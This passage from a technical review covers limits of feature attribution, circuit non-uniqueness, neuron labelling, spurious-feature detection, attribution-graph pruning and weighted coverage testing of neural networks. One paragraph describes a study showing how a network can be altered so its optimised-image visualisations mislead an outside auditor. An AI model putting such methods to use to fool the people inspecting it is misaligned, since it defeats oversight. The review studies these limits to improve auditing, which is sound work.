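They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, when the feature moved by up to 10% of its spread in either direction. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests scored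 single pixels, which are much less meaningful than most latent features, so the results may understate how well the methods work on hidden layers.

The proof also applies to hidden features, because the layers after a hidden layer are a function of its features. Where that function is linear, as between the last hidden layer and a logit, the fourth premise fails and the contributions do predict the effect of any change. Ablation is no substitute, because it gives the rising and the falling example networks the same score. Setting *h* to zero lowers both outputs by 1.

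The theorem does not apply to several uses. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, because it depends only on the network's behaviour at that point. Contribution scores still validly describe how the present output differs from the baseline output. To find the effect of a larger change, one can make the change and run the network.

Brute-force testing takes little compute for one feature. If the output moves by at most 1 for each unit of change in the feature, we can test whether it moves by 0.01 anywhere within a range of 0.05. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value across at least a fifth of that range. Each random trial therefore has at least a 20% chance of detecting the change, and 11 trials have at least a 91% chance. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. The number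 of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so brute force is practical only after another method has narrowed down the candidate features.

### Shapley values and missing features

A 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, makes a different criticism of Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues describe it as providing simple counterexamples in which the exact values conflict with intuition. The problems begin with the formula's assumption that the network has an output for every subset of the features. A network can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to fill in a value, and both of the usual ways to do this have a drawback.

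One way to remove a feature is to fill in values that are plausible given the features that remain. Suppose the output equals *a*, and *b* is an exact copy of *a* that the network ignores. Both are 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and both are 1 on the current input. Since *a* can be inferred from *b*, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 whichever feature is revealed first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.25, even though changing *b* would not affect the output. With a second unused copy, each of the three features would score a sixth, so *a*'s score would fall even though the network had not changed.

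The other way is to fill in each missing value independently of the rest. This gives *a* the full 0.5 and *b* nothing, which is correct for this network. But it means running the network on combinations that never occur, such as *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the score may depend on behaviour that no real input would produce.

The two methods agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, the choice should depend on the purpose. Filling in missing values based on the remaining features measures how informative a feature is about the output. A tester usually wants to know how the network uses the feature instead. Filling in the values independently measures this, but it needs some check that the artificial combinations aren't too unrealistic.

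### More than one correct explanation

Researchers often go from scores to a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour, and from there to an account of what the circuit computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether this process has a single answer, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. The experiments found more than one answer at every stage:

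- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network's computation perfectly when the researchers intervened on it.
- A single algorithm matched several different parts of the network's activation space equally well.

A single neuron illustrates the second result. Suppose a neuron is on only when both inputs are on. If "on" means true, the neuron computes "and". If "on" means false, the same neuron computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Measuring the neuron alone cannot show which reading is correct, although the rest of the network might.

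Larger models do more than one task, which could rule out some of these alternatives, but they also have more components that could form others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines this question in pretrained language models from three families. It tests every subset of a group of neurons that a circuit study would report, to find how much of the group is necessary and whether separate parts of it can each perform the task.

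A specified intervention, such as setting a given neuron to zero on a given input, changes the output by one definite amount. However, more than one circuit or algorithm may explain such results. Testing a proposed explanation against several different criteria can rule out some alternatives, and the 2025 paper points to a framework that requires this. A set of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour even if other sets are too, so showing that the behaviour happens only through that set requires a search for alternatives.

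### From a score to an explanation

Even a perfect importance score does not show what a feature represents. One neuron in an image classifier became a famous example of an uninterpretable mixture because it responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, has since reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This interpretation explains why the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell, but it does not change the neuron's importance for any decision.

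It may be easier to name what a neuron does than researchers used to think. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimated that about 90% of the cases examined in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. In a 2023 project, Cammarata had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different standards. But Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is still about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

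Cammarata acknowledges how much these figures depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which may or may not be part of the same job. Some apparently unrelated activations turned out to be predictions that "boat" would come next, which the automated tool missed because it used only the preceding text. The Hindustan Times reports a more basic objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, that knowing some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something dangerous when it activates together with another.

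A full explanation would also cover those combinations, identifying the parts of the network, what each part computes and how they produce the behaviour together. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued such complete accounts, and its attribution graphs were a step towards them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

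The team changed course partly because of the difficulty, but also because it wants to find out why current models misbehave and to catch them doing it. This is becoming more important because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes their text a less reliable guide. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems where it could measure progress. Complete accounts may still be possible, but these two leading teams no longer plan to wait for them. Anthropic's newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text, which Lindsey describes as more tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

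Even a complete account of how a network uses a feature would not show whether the feature is relevant to the task. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a watermark on an X-ray image, which should play no part in diagnosing a disease. If another network has to sort the same images by the hospital that made them, the watermark may be the best evidence available. The watermark feature could have the same score, name and path to the output in both networks.

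## Choosing which features to visualise

Some questions about a feature, such as whether it should matter for the task, require a person to look at it. But a layer may have thousands of features and a person can inspect only a few dozen at a time, so analysts usually rank the features by importance and inspect the highest-scoring ones. As a result, they don't see or label the features with lower scores.

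### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used a ranking to look for spurious features in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They treated the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 classifier as the features. Judging every feature for every class would have taken about two million decisions, so they scored feature *j* for class *i* as

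$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the feature's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the trained parameter connecting the feature to the class's logit. This is activation times outgoing weight, averaged over the class. They kept the five highest-scoring features for each class.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then saw each feature in three kinds of picture: the five images in the class that activated the feature most, a heatmap over each image, and versions of the images altered to activate the feature more strongly. Each kind can help resolve ambiguities in the others. In one case, the original images contained ground, water and sky, and the heatmaps highlighted the ground. In another, the heatmaps covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered images amplified only the wires.

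The workers also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. They decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature. Singla and Feizi called it core if most of them chose the main object, and spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

To limit the cost, the study covered only 232 classes, chosen because various models were especially accurate or inaccurate on them. Workers judged 1,000 of the 1,160 features, five per class, to be core and 160 to be spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 93 classes, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Since the classes were not a random sample, the 14% rate of spurious features may not hold for the rest of ImageNet.

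Each label was based on five images, so Singla and Feizi checked whether it held for more. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and asked other workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. In 152 of 160 cases, most workers thought the heatmaps focused on the same thing. However, 65 images are only about 5% of a class, so the check provides little evidence about what the feature responds to when it is weakly active.

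The features also came from an adversarially trained network, one trained on altered images to make it robust. People find such a network's features easier to recognise, but ordinary networks are more accurate and more widely used. If an ordinary network uses a cue that the robust one doesn't, this method will miss it. Singla and Feizi add that the pictures may not reveal properties that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender.

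### Selecting features by their link to errors

An earlier method ranked features by their mutual information with the network's errors, which measures how much knowing a feature's value helps predict whether the network is wrong. Singla and Feizi rejected this method because a network can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose every training photograph of a duck includes water and the network detects only the water. It would classify all of those ducks correctly, so the water feature would not help predict errors, but the network would fail on ducks photographed on land. In their tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes while relying mostly on spurious features such as water.

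A feature's link to errors is still useful to someone fixing the mistakes a network already makes. Users also don't have to commit to a single ranking. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists each unit's error rate and activation rate next to the example that activates it most, and lets users rank and filter the list.

### How the pictures are made

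Researchers find a feature's top-activating inputs by running a dataset through the network and sorting the inputs by the feature's activation. For a language model, the results are snippets of text with the activating words highlighted.

Heatmaps show where in an image a feature is active. In networks like ResNet-50, each feature in the last hidden layer is the average of a grid of activations, so enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives a heatmap. For networks without a convenient grid, a method called RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the feature's activation changes.

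An optimised image is one that a computer has adjusted to activate the feature strongly. Starting from random noise or a photograph *x*, the computer repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation $h_i$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x},$$

where η is the step size. Further constraints usually keep the result from turning into noise. The attraction is that the picture may isolate what the feature responds to, whereas a photograph of a cougar contains everything else that happened to be there.

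### Why optimised images can mislead

Optimised images can be unrelated to what a feature does on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from images undergoing optimisation, with 99.49% accuracy, and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. Applying this to the whole last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical optimised images without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such methods to deceive an outside auditor who relied on optimised images.

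Few networks will have been sabotaged like this, so it matters more how well the pictures work on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues fed the optimised image for each class back into an unmodified Inception-V1 and compared its activations with those of photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimised image were about as different from those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. They became more similar only in the last third. The optimised image therefore activates the final unit by a largely different route through the network than photographs do. This experiment tested only one ordinary network, and optimised images from adversarially trained networks, like the one Singla and Feizi used, may do better.

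Feature visualisation also has a mathematical limit, because we can infer little about a function from its highest point. Suppose two features respond to how furry an animal looks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first feature's activation equals the furriness. The second's stays at 0 until the furriness reaches 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1. The same images activate both features most and least, but at a furriness of 0.8 the first has an activation of 0.8 and the second has an activation of 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images activate a feature most and least isn't enough to predict reliably even whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

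They conclude that optimised images are suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and recommend always showing real examples as well. The furry-animal problem also affects real examples if they all come from the top of the activation range. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by showing text at activation levels from a feature's maximum down to zero.

### Pruning a graph before display

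Ameisen and colleagues prune their attribution graphs before anyone views them, because the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the links that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and links by a factor of 500. The open-source package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* uses the same two thresholds by default and also limits each graph to 7,500 features.

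The default settings therefore discard about a fifth of the influence. The table shows how other thresholds affect the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from pruned nodes or reconstruction errors, with nodes weighted by their influence.

| Influence threshold for nodes | Nodes displayed | Completeness |
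|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default threshold leaves 55 nodes, few enough to read. Raising it to 0.95 adds 181 nodes that share roughly 15% of the influence, or less than 0.1% each on average. Together, the added nodes have as much influence as about ten average nodes in the default graph.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, and the choice can greatly change the resulting graph. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned a single graph at three settings and got 625, 6,917 and 25,478 links, which kept 78%, 88% and 93% of the influence. Parekh proposes keeping only the links that survive every setting. In this example, those were the same 625 links that the most severe setting kept. Comparing the settings shows that these links don't depend on the threshold within the tested range, but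 it can't recover anything that the most severe setting removed.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for well-known people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore omits the "unable to answer" features, although the model might not have answered if they had been active. The researchers found these features by comparing questions like this one with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

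### What a short list hides

Visualising only the top-ranked features works well if importance is concentrated in a few features and the spurious ones are among them. In Salient ImageNet, however, at least 19 classes had a spurious feature at each rank from one to five, and there were more at ranks four and five than higher up. Singla and Feizi suggest inspecting more than five features per class, and their counts give no reason to think the sixth is less likely to be spurious than the fifth.

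Averages also hide features that decide only a few cases, like the unit for the word "short". A feature that adds 10 to a logit on 1% of a class's images has an average contribution of 0.1, so it ranks below one that adds 0.5 to every image. But if the logit usually exceeds the next highest by 3, only the rare feature can decide the outcome by itself. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a test of explanations for text classifiers, uses a feature's maximum contribution over a class's examples instead of its average. This would rank the rare feature first, but one strange example could also push an unimportant feature up the list. Showing the top features by both measures is a simple compromise.

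Singla and Feizi selected the features with the highest values of $IV_{i,j}$. This would leave out a feature that strongly lowers a class's logit, because its score would be negative. Ranking by absolute value would include it.

Analysts sometimes remove features for reasons other than importance before ranking them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a study of six image models, excluded sparse-autoencoder units active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model. Such units are hard to interpret from a few pictures, but they may still be important to the network.

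### Random features and tested labels

The simplest remedy is to inspect some randomly chosen features as well. If 60 features drawn at random from below the cut include no spurious ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the features there are spurious. With 20 features, we can only be confident that fewer than 14% are. The sample should include only features that are active on the inputs of interest. Ameisen and colleagues publish 50 randomly sampled features alongside the ones in their case studies. *ConEx* (2026) also samples at random in its user study, but only from the ten most influential concepts in each class, so the sample can't include concepts that the ranking missed.

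Labels need testing on new inputs, because examples from ordinary data can suggest the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, a rare case where every possible input can be tested. They first labelled the features from ordinary text, then plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 additions and found many mistakes in their labels. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next in the text, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so it would be inactive on 7 + 8.

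Most subjects have no complete list of inputs, but an analyst can test competing labels for a feature by writing new inputs on which the labels' predictions differ. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* does this for attribution graphs. It selects nodes by cumulative influence and then measures their activations on prompts written to isolate particular concepts.

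*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even if a feature's label is correct, showing that the feature affects the output requires an intervention such as ablation.

### Whether the pictures help people

Many studies ask people whether they understand a feature. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at visualisations and said whether each feature was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". Colin and colleagues found a good reason to distrust such answers. People were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than in their descriptions of the other five models' features, but they were worst at predicting where DINOv2's features would be active.

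Colin and colleagues used gradient × activation to choose the three most important features for each of 559 images. For each feature, they showed people an optimised image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps, then asked them to click where the feature would be active in a new image. The median scores for the six models ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect click. The analysis covered 377 people across this task and a second one, in which they described features in words. People can evidently learn about a feature from these pictures, although the clicking task doesn't test whether they can tell when a feature is absent.

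Colin and colleagues replaced an older task in which people saw strongly and weakly activating images and chose which of two new images would activate the feature. When they swapped the older task's strongly activating images for nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, where guessing would give 50%. People could evidently rule out the wrong answer without understanding the feature, so the older results were too optimistic.

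Predicting a feature is easier than predicting the network's decision, which is usually the real aim. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement for explanations that are supposed to improve decisions, and tests it by asking participants to predict the AI's decision on 20 cases. A person who knows the right answer can predict an accurate classifier's output without any explanation, so *VisionLogic* (2025) tells its participants to focus on what the model will do, not on what they think is correct.

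Poché and colleagues measured the size of this problem using language models instead of people. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the concepts that scored above an importance threshold for each class, along with words that strongly activated each concept. They then asked it to predict a classifier's outputs on new texts. In one task, the classifier identified a person's occupation from a biography. The explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini knew the class names, but they helped when the researchers replaced a name like "Surgeon" with "Class_0", which made general knowledge less useful.

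The type of feature also mattered. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations by adding up non-negative parts, did best overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent components came next, while principal components did worse than no explanation. Visualising a Bayesian-network abstraction built on principal components may therefore be unhelpful. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might not.

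Neither experiment tested whether an importance score is a good way to choose which features to show, because both showed only high-scoring ones. A direct test would show one group of people the top-ranked features and another group random features that are active about as often. Both groups would then predict the network's decisions on new inputs, including some that it gets wrong.

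## Weighting test coverage and generating tests

Software testers use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. For an ordinary program, coverage is often the share of lines of code that the tests run. For a neural network, it is the share of listed internal conditions that the tests trigger, and importance scores can make some conditions count more than others. Weighting the conditions is reasonable, but in the main experiments the weights were too similar to change the measure much and did not clearly help find more failures. It is also doubtful that higher coverage of any kind makes a test set better at finding failures.

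### From neurons to feature intervals

Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with the DeepXplore testing tool, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. In the second hidden layer of the two-pixel network, the image (0, 1) activates *p* and *r* but not *q*, so coverage is two thirds at a threshold of zero. The adversarial image (0.1, 1) activates the same two neurons, so adding it to the test set leaves coverage at two thirds, even though it is the only test that reveals a failure.

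The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) added adversarial images from four attacks to the test sets of three small digit classifiers. Neuron coverage did not change in 9 of the 12 cases. One of the later, finer measures divides each neuron's range into as many as 1,000 sections and counts the sections that the tests reach, but it still treats every neuron alike.

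Berthier and colleagues replaced neurons with the features of their Bayesian-network abstraction. The conditions to cover are the feature intervals. If feature *f* has $m_f$ intervals and the tests hit $k_f$ of them, the interval coverage of *n* features is

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f \frac{k_f}{m_f}.$$

An interval counts as hit if its probability is at least ε after the abstraction's probability tables are refitted to the test set. The later Liverpool experiments set ε to 10⁻⁸, so a single image in an interval should be enough for it to count as hit.

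### What the weights change

After 100 attempts to generate new tests, the median interval coverage in the Liverpool experiments was about 0.87. This leaves 13% of the conditions untested, and the measure gives no indication of whether they matter. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, their 2023 paper, therefore replaced the equal shares with importance weights that sum to 1:

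$$\text{WCov} = \sum_f w_f\,\frac{k_f}{m_f}.$$

Each interval of feature *f* is now worth $w_f/m_f$, even if no realistic image can reach it.

If every weight is above zero, weighted and unweighted coverage both reach 1 only when the tests hit every interval. The weights therefore affect only the scores of incomplete test sets and the order in which a generator targets the uncovered intervals.

Feature weights affect coverage scores very little if they are nearly equal. In the paper's main example, which has nine features, equal weights would be 0.111 each. The heaviest feature has a weight of 0.166, and the other eight lie between 0.091 and 0.116. With seven intervals per feature, the weighted and unweighted coverage of a test set can differ by at most about 0.05. A difference that large would require a very unusual test set that covered every interval of two features but only one interval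 of each of the others.

These distance-based weights may also emphasize the wrong features, because they do not measure a feature's effect on the network's output.

### Covering combinations of intervals

A test set can hit every interval and still miss most combinations of intervals. Dependence coverage addresses this using the abstraction's conditional probability tables, which exist for every feature after the first chosen layer. Each entry in a table pairs one interval of the feature with one combination of intervals in the preceding layer. If feature *f* has $t_f$ entries and the tests cover $c_f$ of them, weighted dependence coverage is

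$$\text{WDCov} = \sum_f w'_f\,\frac{c_f}{t_f},$$

where the sum leaves out the first layer and the weights $w'_f$ are rescaled to sum to 1 without it. The unweighted version uses equal weights.

An entry counts as covered if its conditional probability is at least ε. It also counts as covered if no test hits the feature's interval, because that gap already lowers interval coverage.

Alshareef gives an example with two features per layer and three intervals per feature, so each table has 3 × 9 = 27 entries. One feature has a weight of 0.173, and the tests cover 26 of the entries in its table. The features outside the first layer have a total weight of 0.8687, so this feature contributes 0.173/0.8687 × 26/27, or about 0.192.

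Berthier and colleagues combine interval coverage with dependence coverage by multiplying them. The 2023 paper also allows averaging them feature by feature, with first-layer features contributing only their interval coverage. The choice matters because the average of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never lower than their product. For instance, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.72 and an average of 0.85.

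### Solving for a new test

The test generator is an extension of DeepConcolic, a tool that alternates between running the network on real inputs and solving equations for new ones. It begins with 10 or 100 test images that the network classifies correctly, and then repeats these steps:

1. List the intervals that the current tests miss, and choose one belonging to the feature with the highest weight.
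2. Find the existing test whose value for that feature is closest to the interval.
3. Solve for the smallest change to that test that would move the feature into the interval.
4. Discard the new image if it differs too much from the old one.
5. Run the network on the new image. If the label is unchanged, add the image to the test set. If the label has changed, record the image as adversarial.

The unweighted generator works in the same way but ignores the weights in the first step.

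The third step is a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which a solver minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The solver looks for an image $x'$ that minimises the largest change to any pixel,

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \text{subject to } a \le \lambda(x') < b,$$

where λ is the feature's value and *a* and *b* are the ends of the interval. Further constraints describe the network's arithmetic up to the feature's layer. This works only if the feature is a weighted sum of neuron values, which is true of principal and independent components.

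Suppose *p* is the feature in the two-pixel network, and no test has yet reached the interval that starts at 3.7. Near the image (0, 1), *p* equals 7 times the first pixel plus 3 times the second, so its value at that image is 3. The second pixel is already at its maximum, so the smallest change that raises *p* to 3.7 is to increase the first pixel to 0.1. The network gives the new image a different label, so the generator has found the earlier adversarial example by filling a gap in coverage.

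In a larger network, the solver's solution often misses the target interval. The linear constraints require only that a ReLU's output be at least as large as both zero and its input, so the solution can include activations that the network would never produce. Berthier and colleagues add that reducing a layer to a few features loses further precision, and that a new image can end up further from the interval than the old one. The generator keeps these images because rejecting them would soon leave it with no new starting points.

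The generator gives a new image the original's label if the two are close enough, and no person checks that the label is correct. The number of reported failures therefore depends on the distance allowed in the fourth step.

### A run on Fashion-MNIST

The 2023 paper's one detailed example uses a network that classifies small greyscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset with 89% accuracy. The abstraction has three principal components in each of three layers. Each component has five uniform intervals plus two open-ended outer ones, making 9 × 7 = 63 intervals to cover. Both generators started with 10 images and made 100 attempts.

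| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at the start | 0.8095 | 0.8409 |
| After the first new interval | 0.8254 | 0.8646 |
| After the second | 0.8413 | 0.8805 |
| After the third | – | 0.8964 |
| New tests with the label unchanged | 25 | 27 |
| Adversarial inputs | 1 | 3 |

In the unweighted run, coverage starts at 51/63 and each new interval adds 1/63, or 0.0159. In the weighted run, the first new interval belongs to the heaviest feature and adds 0.1661/7 = 0.0237. The other two belong to a feature with the average weight, 0.1111, so they add 0.0159 each, the same as in the unweighted run. Alshareef and colleagues nevertheless describe all three as high-weight intervals.

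The weighted generator did better in this run, covering one more interval and finding two more adversarial inputs. But aiming at the heaviest feature explains little of its 0.055 lead in final coverage. Its score was already 0.031 higher before it generated anything, and covering one more interval of average weight accounts for another 0.016. The two runs started from randomly drawn images, so a difference of one interval could be due to chance.

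### Problems with the coverage figures

The 2023 paper concludes that weighted metrics achieve higher coverage than the original ones. Alshareef's thesis lists every run on Fashion-MNIST, so readers can check this conclusion. On average across the 32 runs that began with 10 images, unweighted interval coverage rose from 0.690 to 0.713, while weighted interval coverage rose from 0.675 to 0.757. The weighted runs gained more on their own measure, but there are several reasons to doubt that the weights caused the larger gain.

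Many unweighted runs start at a coverage of 0.333, and most of these never improve. This happens when each feature has a single uniform interval covering the whole range of the training data, plus the two outer intervals. Ordinary images fall only in the middle interval, so coverage is one third. The outer intervals contain no training images, and reaching them may require images unlike anything the network is supposed to handle.

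The weights can't be the reason the weighted runs start at higher values, although the thesis says they are. If the tests hit one interval out of three for every feature, weighted coverage is also one third, because the weights sum to 1. One weighted run of this kind starts at 0.563. For that to be correct, ten ordinary test images would have to reach about ten intervals that none of the 20,000 training images reached. Another weighted run starts at 0.3295, which is below the lowest possible value.

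The unweighted figures have a different problem, because many of them seem too high. With three uniform intervals and two outer ones, ordinary images should cover at most 3/5 of the intervals, or 0.6. But all eight unweighted runs of this kind that began with 100 images start at 0.867. This is exactly the result one would get if the images covered three fifths of the first layer's intervals and the software counted every interval in the other two layers as covered:

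$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{3}{5} + 1 + 1\right) = 0.867.$$

With five uniform intervals, the same calculation gives 0.905, which is the starting value of five of the eight runs.

A likely cause is how missing data is handled. The abstraction calculates the probability of a later interval from the combinations of intervals in the previous layer. If a combination never occurs in the test set, its row of the table has no data, and software commonly fills such a row with equal probabilities. Every later interval then gets a probability above 10⁻⁸ and counts as hit, even if no image has reached it. If this explanation is right, the 51 intervals covered at the start of the unweighted Fashion-MNIST run include all 42 in the later layers, and only the other 9 are known to have been hit by the ten images.

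The weighted run must have used a somewhat different counting method, because two of its three new intervals were in the second layer. The two sets of figures may therefore not be comparable, even before weighting.

The combined measures are also hard to compare. The thesis describes the unweighted total as a product and the weighted total as an average, which would raise the weighted figures for any test set. But some of the recorded weighted totals are 0.333, which is too low for an average. When the tests hit only the middle interval of three, at least two thirds of each table counts as covered, so the average for a later feature is at least 0.5. It is unclear which formula produced the recorded weighted totals.

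A fair comparison would start both generators from the same images and score both finished test sets with both measures.

### Whether weighting finds more failures

The number of failures found matters more than even a correct coverage figure would, and the thesis records it too. The table below leaves out the 100-image runs that used independent component analysis, because the weighted and unweighted runs can't safely count as independent evidence. Each weighted run's time has the same four digits after the decimal point as its unweighted counterpart's, although the whole seconds differ.

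| Starting images | Target | Runs per generator | Adversarial inputs, unweighted | Adversarial inputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Intervals | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | Dependence | 32 | 17 | 38 |
| 100 | Intervals | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| 100 | Dependence | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| All | | 96 | 50 | 68 |

The weighted generator found more in total, 68 compared with 50, but 15 of the 68 came from a single run. Without that run, its total is 53. The number of runs that found anything is more informative, and it was 22 of 96 without weights and 27 of 96 with them. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so these results neither show that weighting helps nor rule out a modest benefit.

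The results also suggest that raising coverage and finding failures are largely separate. The two runs that found the most adversarial inputs, 15 and 9, ended with the same coverage they started with. The solver makes small changes to images, and some of these cross a decision boundary whether or not they reach a new interval.

The generator is slow at finding adversarial inputs. A typical run took around 25 minutes, and runs found less than one adversarial input on average. FGSM, which made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify most images, needs only one forward and one backward pass per image. The generator is supposed to have the advantage of searching neglected regions, so it might find failures that gradient attacks miss. The thesis shows examples of the adversarial images but doesn't compare them with the failures that gradient attacks find.

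The weights would be easy to test. Researchers could run the generator from the same images with the targets ordered from highest weight to lowest, from lowest to highest, and randomly. If the weights identify the features most in need of testing, starting with the highest weights should find the most failures.

### Clusters of important neurons

DeepImportance, the method of Gerasimou and colleagues, ignores most neurons and looks for combinations of values among the few most important ones. Its scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, so unlike the Liverpool weights, they depend on how the network computes its output.

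The method first adds up each neuron's relevance over the training images and keeps the top *m* neurons in one layer, usually the last hidden layer. It then divides each neuron's training activations into clusters of similar values. An automatic measure of how well separated the clusters are chooses their number, which was between two and four in the main experiments. Each test image is assigned to the nearest combination of cluster centres, and coverage is

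$$\text{IDC} = \frac{\text{number of combinations that the tests reach}}{\prod_i k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of clusters for neuron *i*. Suppose there are two important neurons, each with a low and a high cluster. A test set with one image where both are low and another where both are high has reached all four clusters but only two of the four combinations, so its coverage is 0.5.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. In the experiments, 6 neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and 12 neurons gave between 4,096 and 69,984. MNIST's 10,000 test images could cover at most about a seventh of 69,984 combinations. Some combinations may also be impossible for any real image, and the method cannot exclude them. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of *m* more than the quality of the tests.

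Gerasimou and colleagues first checked that the method picks out important neurons. They changed the pixels most relevant to each decision and measured how far the selected neurons' activations moved. In LeNet-5, one of the digit classifiers, the average distance was 4.18 for the selected neurons and 0.93 for random ones. Relevance propagation chose both the neurons and the pixels, which weakens this evidence. Ablating the neurons and measuring the change in the output would have been more convincing.

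They then compared noise in the most relevant 2% of pixels with noise in the same number of random pixels. For LeNet-4 with six neurons, adding the images with random noise to the test set raised coverage from 58.8% to 64.2%, while adding those with targeted noise raised it to 65.8%. Targeted noise raised coverage more for all five networks, including one that steers a car, but the differences were small. The other coverage measures mostly rose more with random noise.

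The next table shows the effect of adding noisy or adversarial images to LeNet-5's test set. The last column is the share of neurons whose activation on at least one test image exceeds their highest activation in training. The BIM attack applies FGSM repeatedly, and the JSMA attack changes the pixels that most affect the output.

| Test set | Importance-driven coverage, 6 neurons | Neuron coverage | Neurons above training maximum |
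|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Plus random noise | 48.1% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Plus FGSM | 51.6% | 75.3% | 71.3% |
| Plus BIM | 51.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Plus JSMA | 49.8% | 75.3% | 21.1% |
| Plus Carlini and Wagner | 49.8% | 75.3% | 13.8% |

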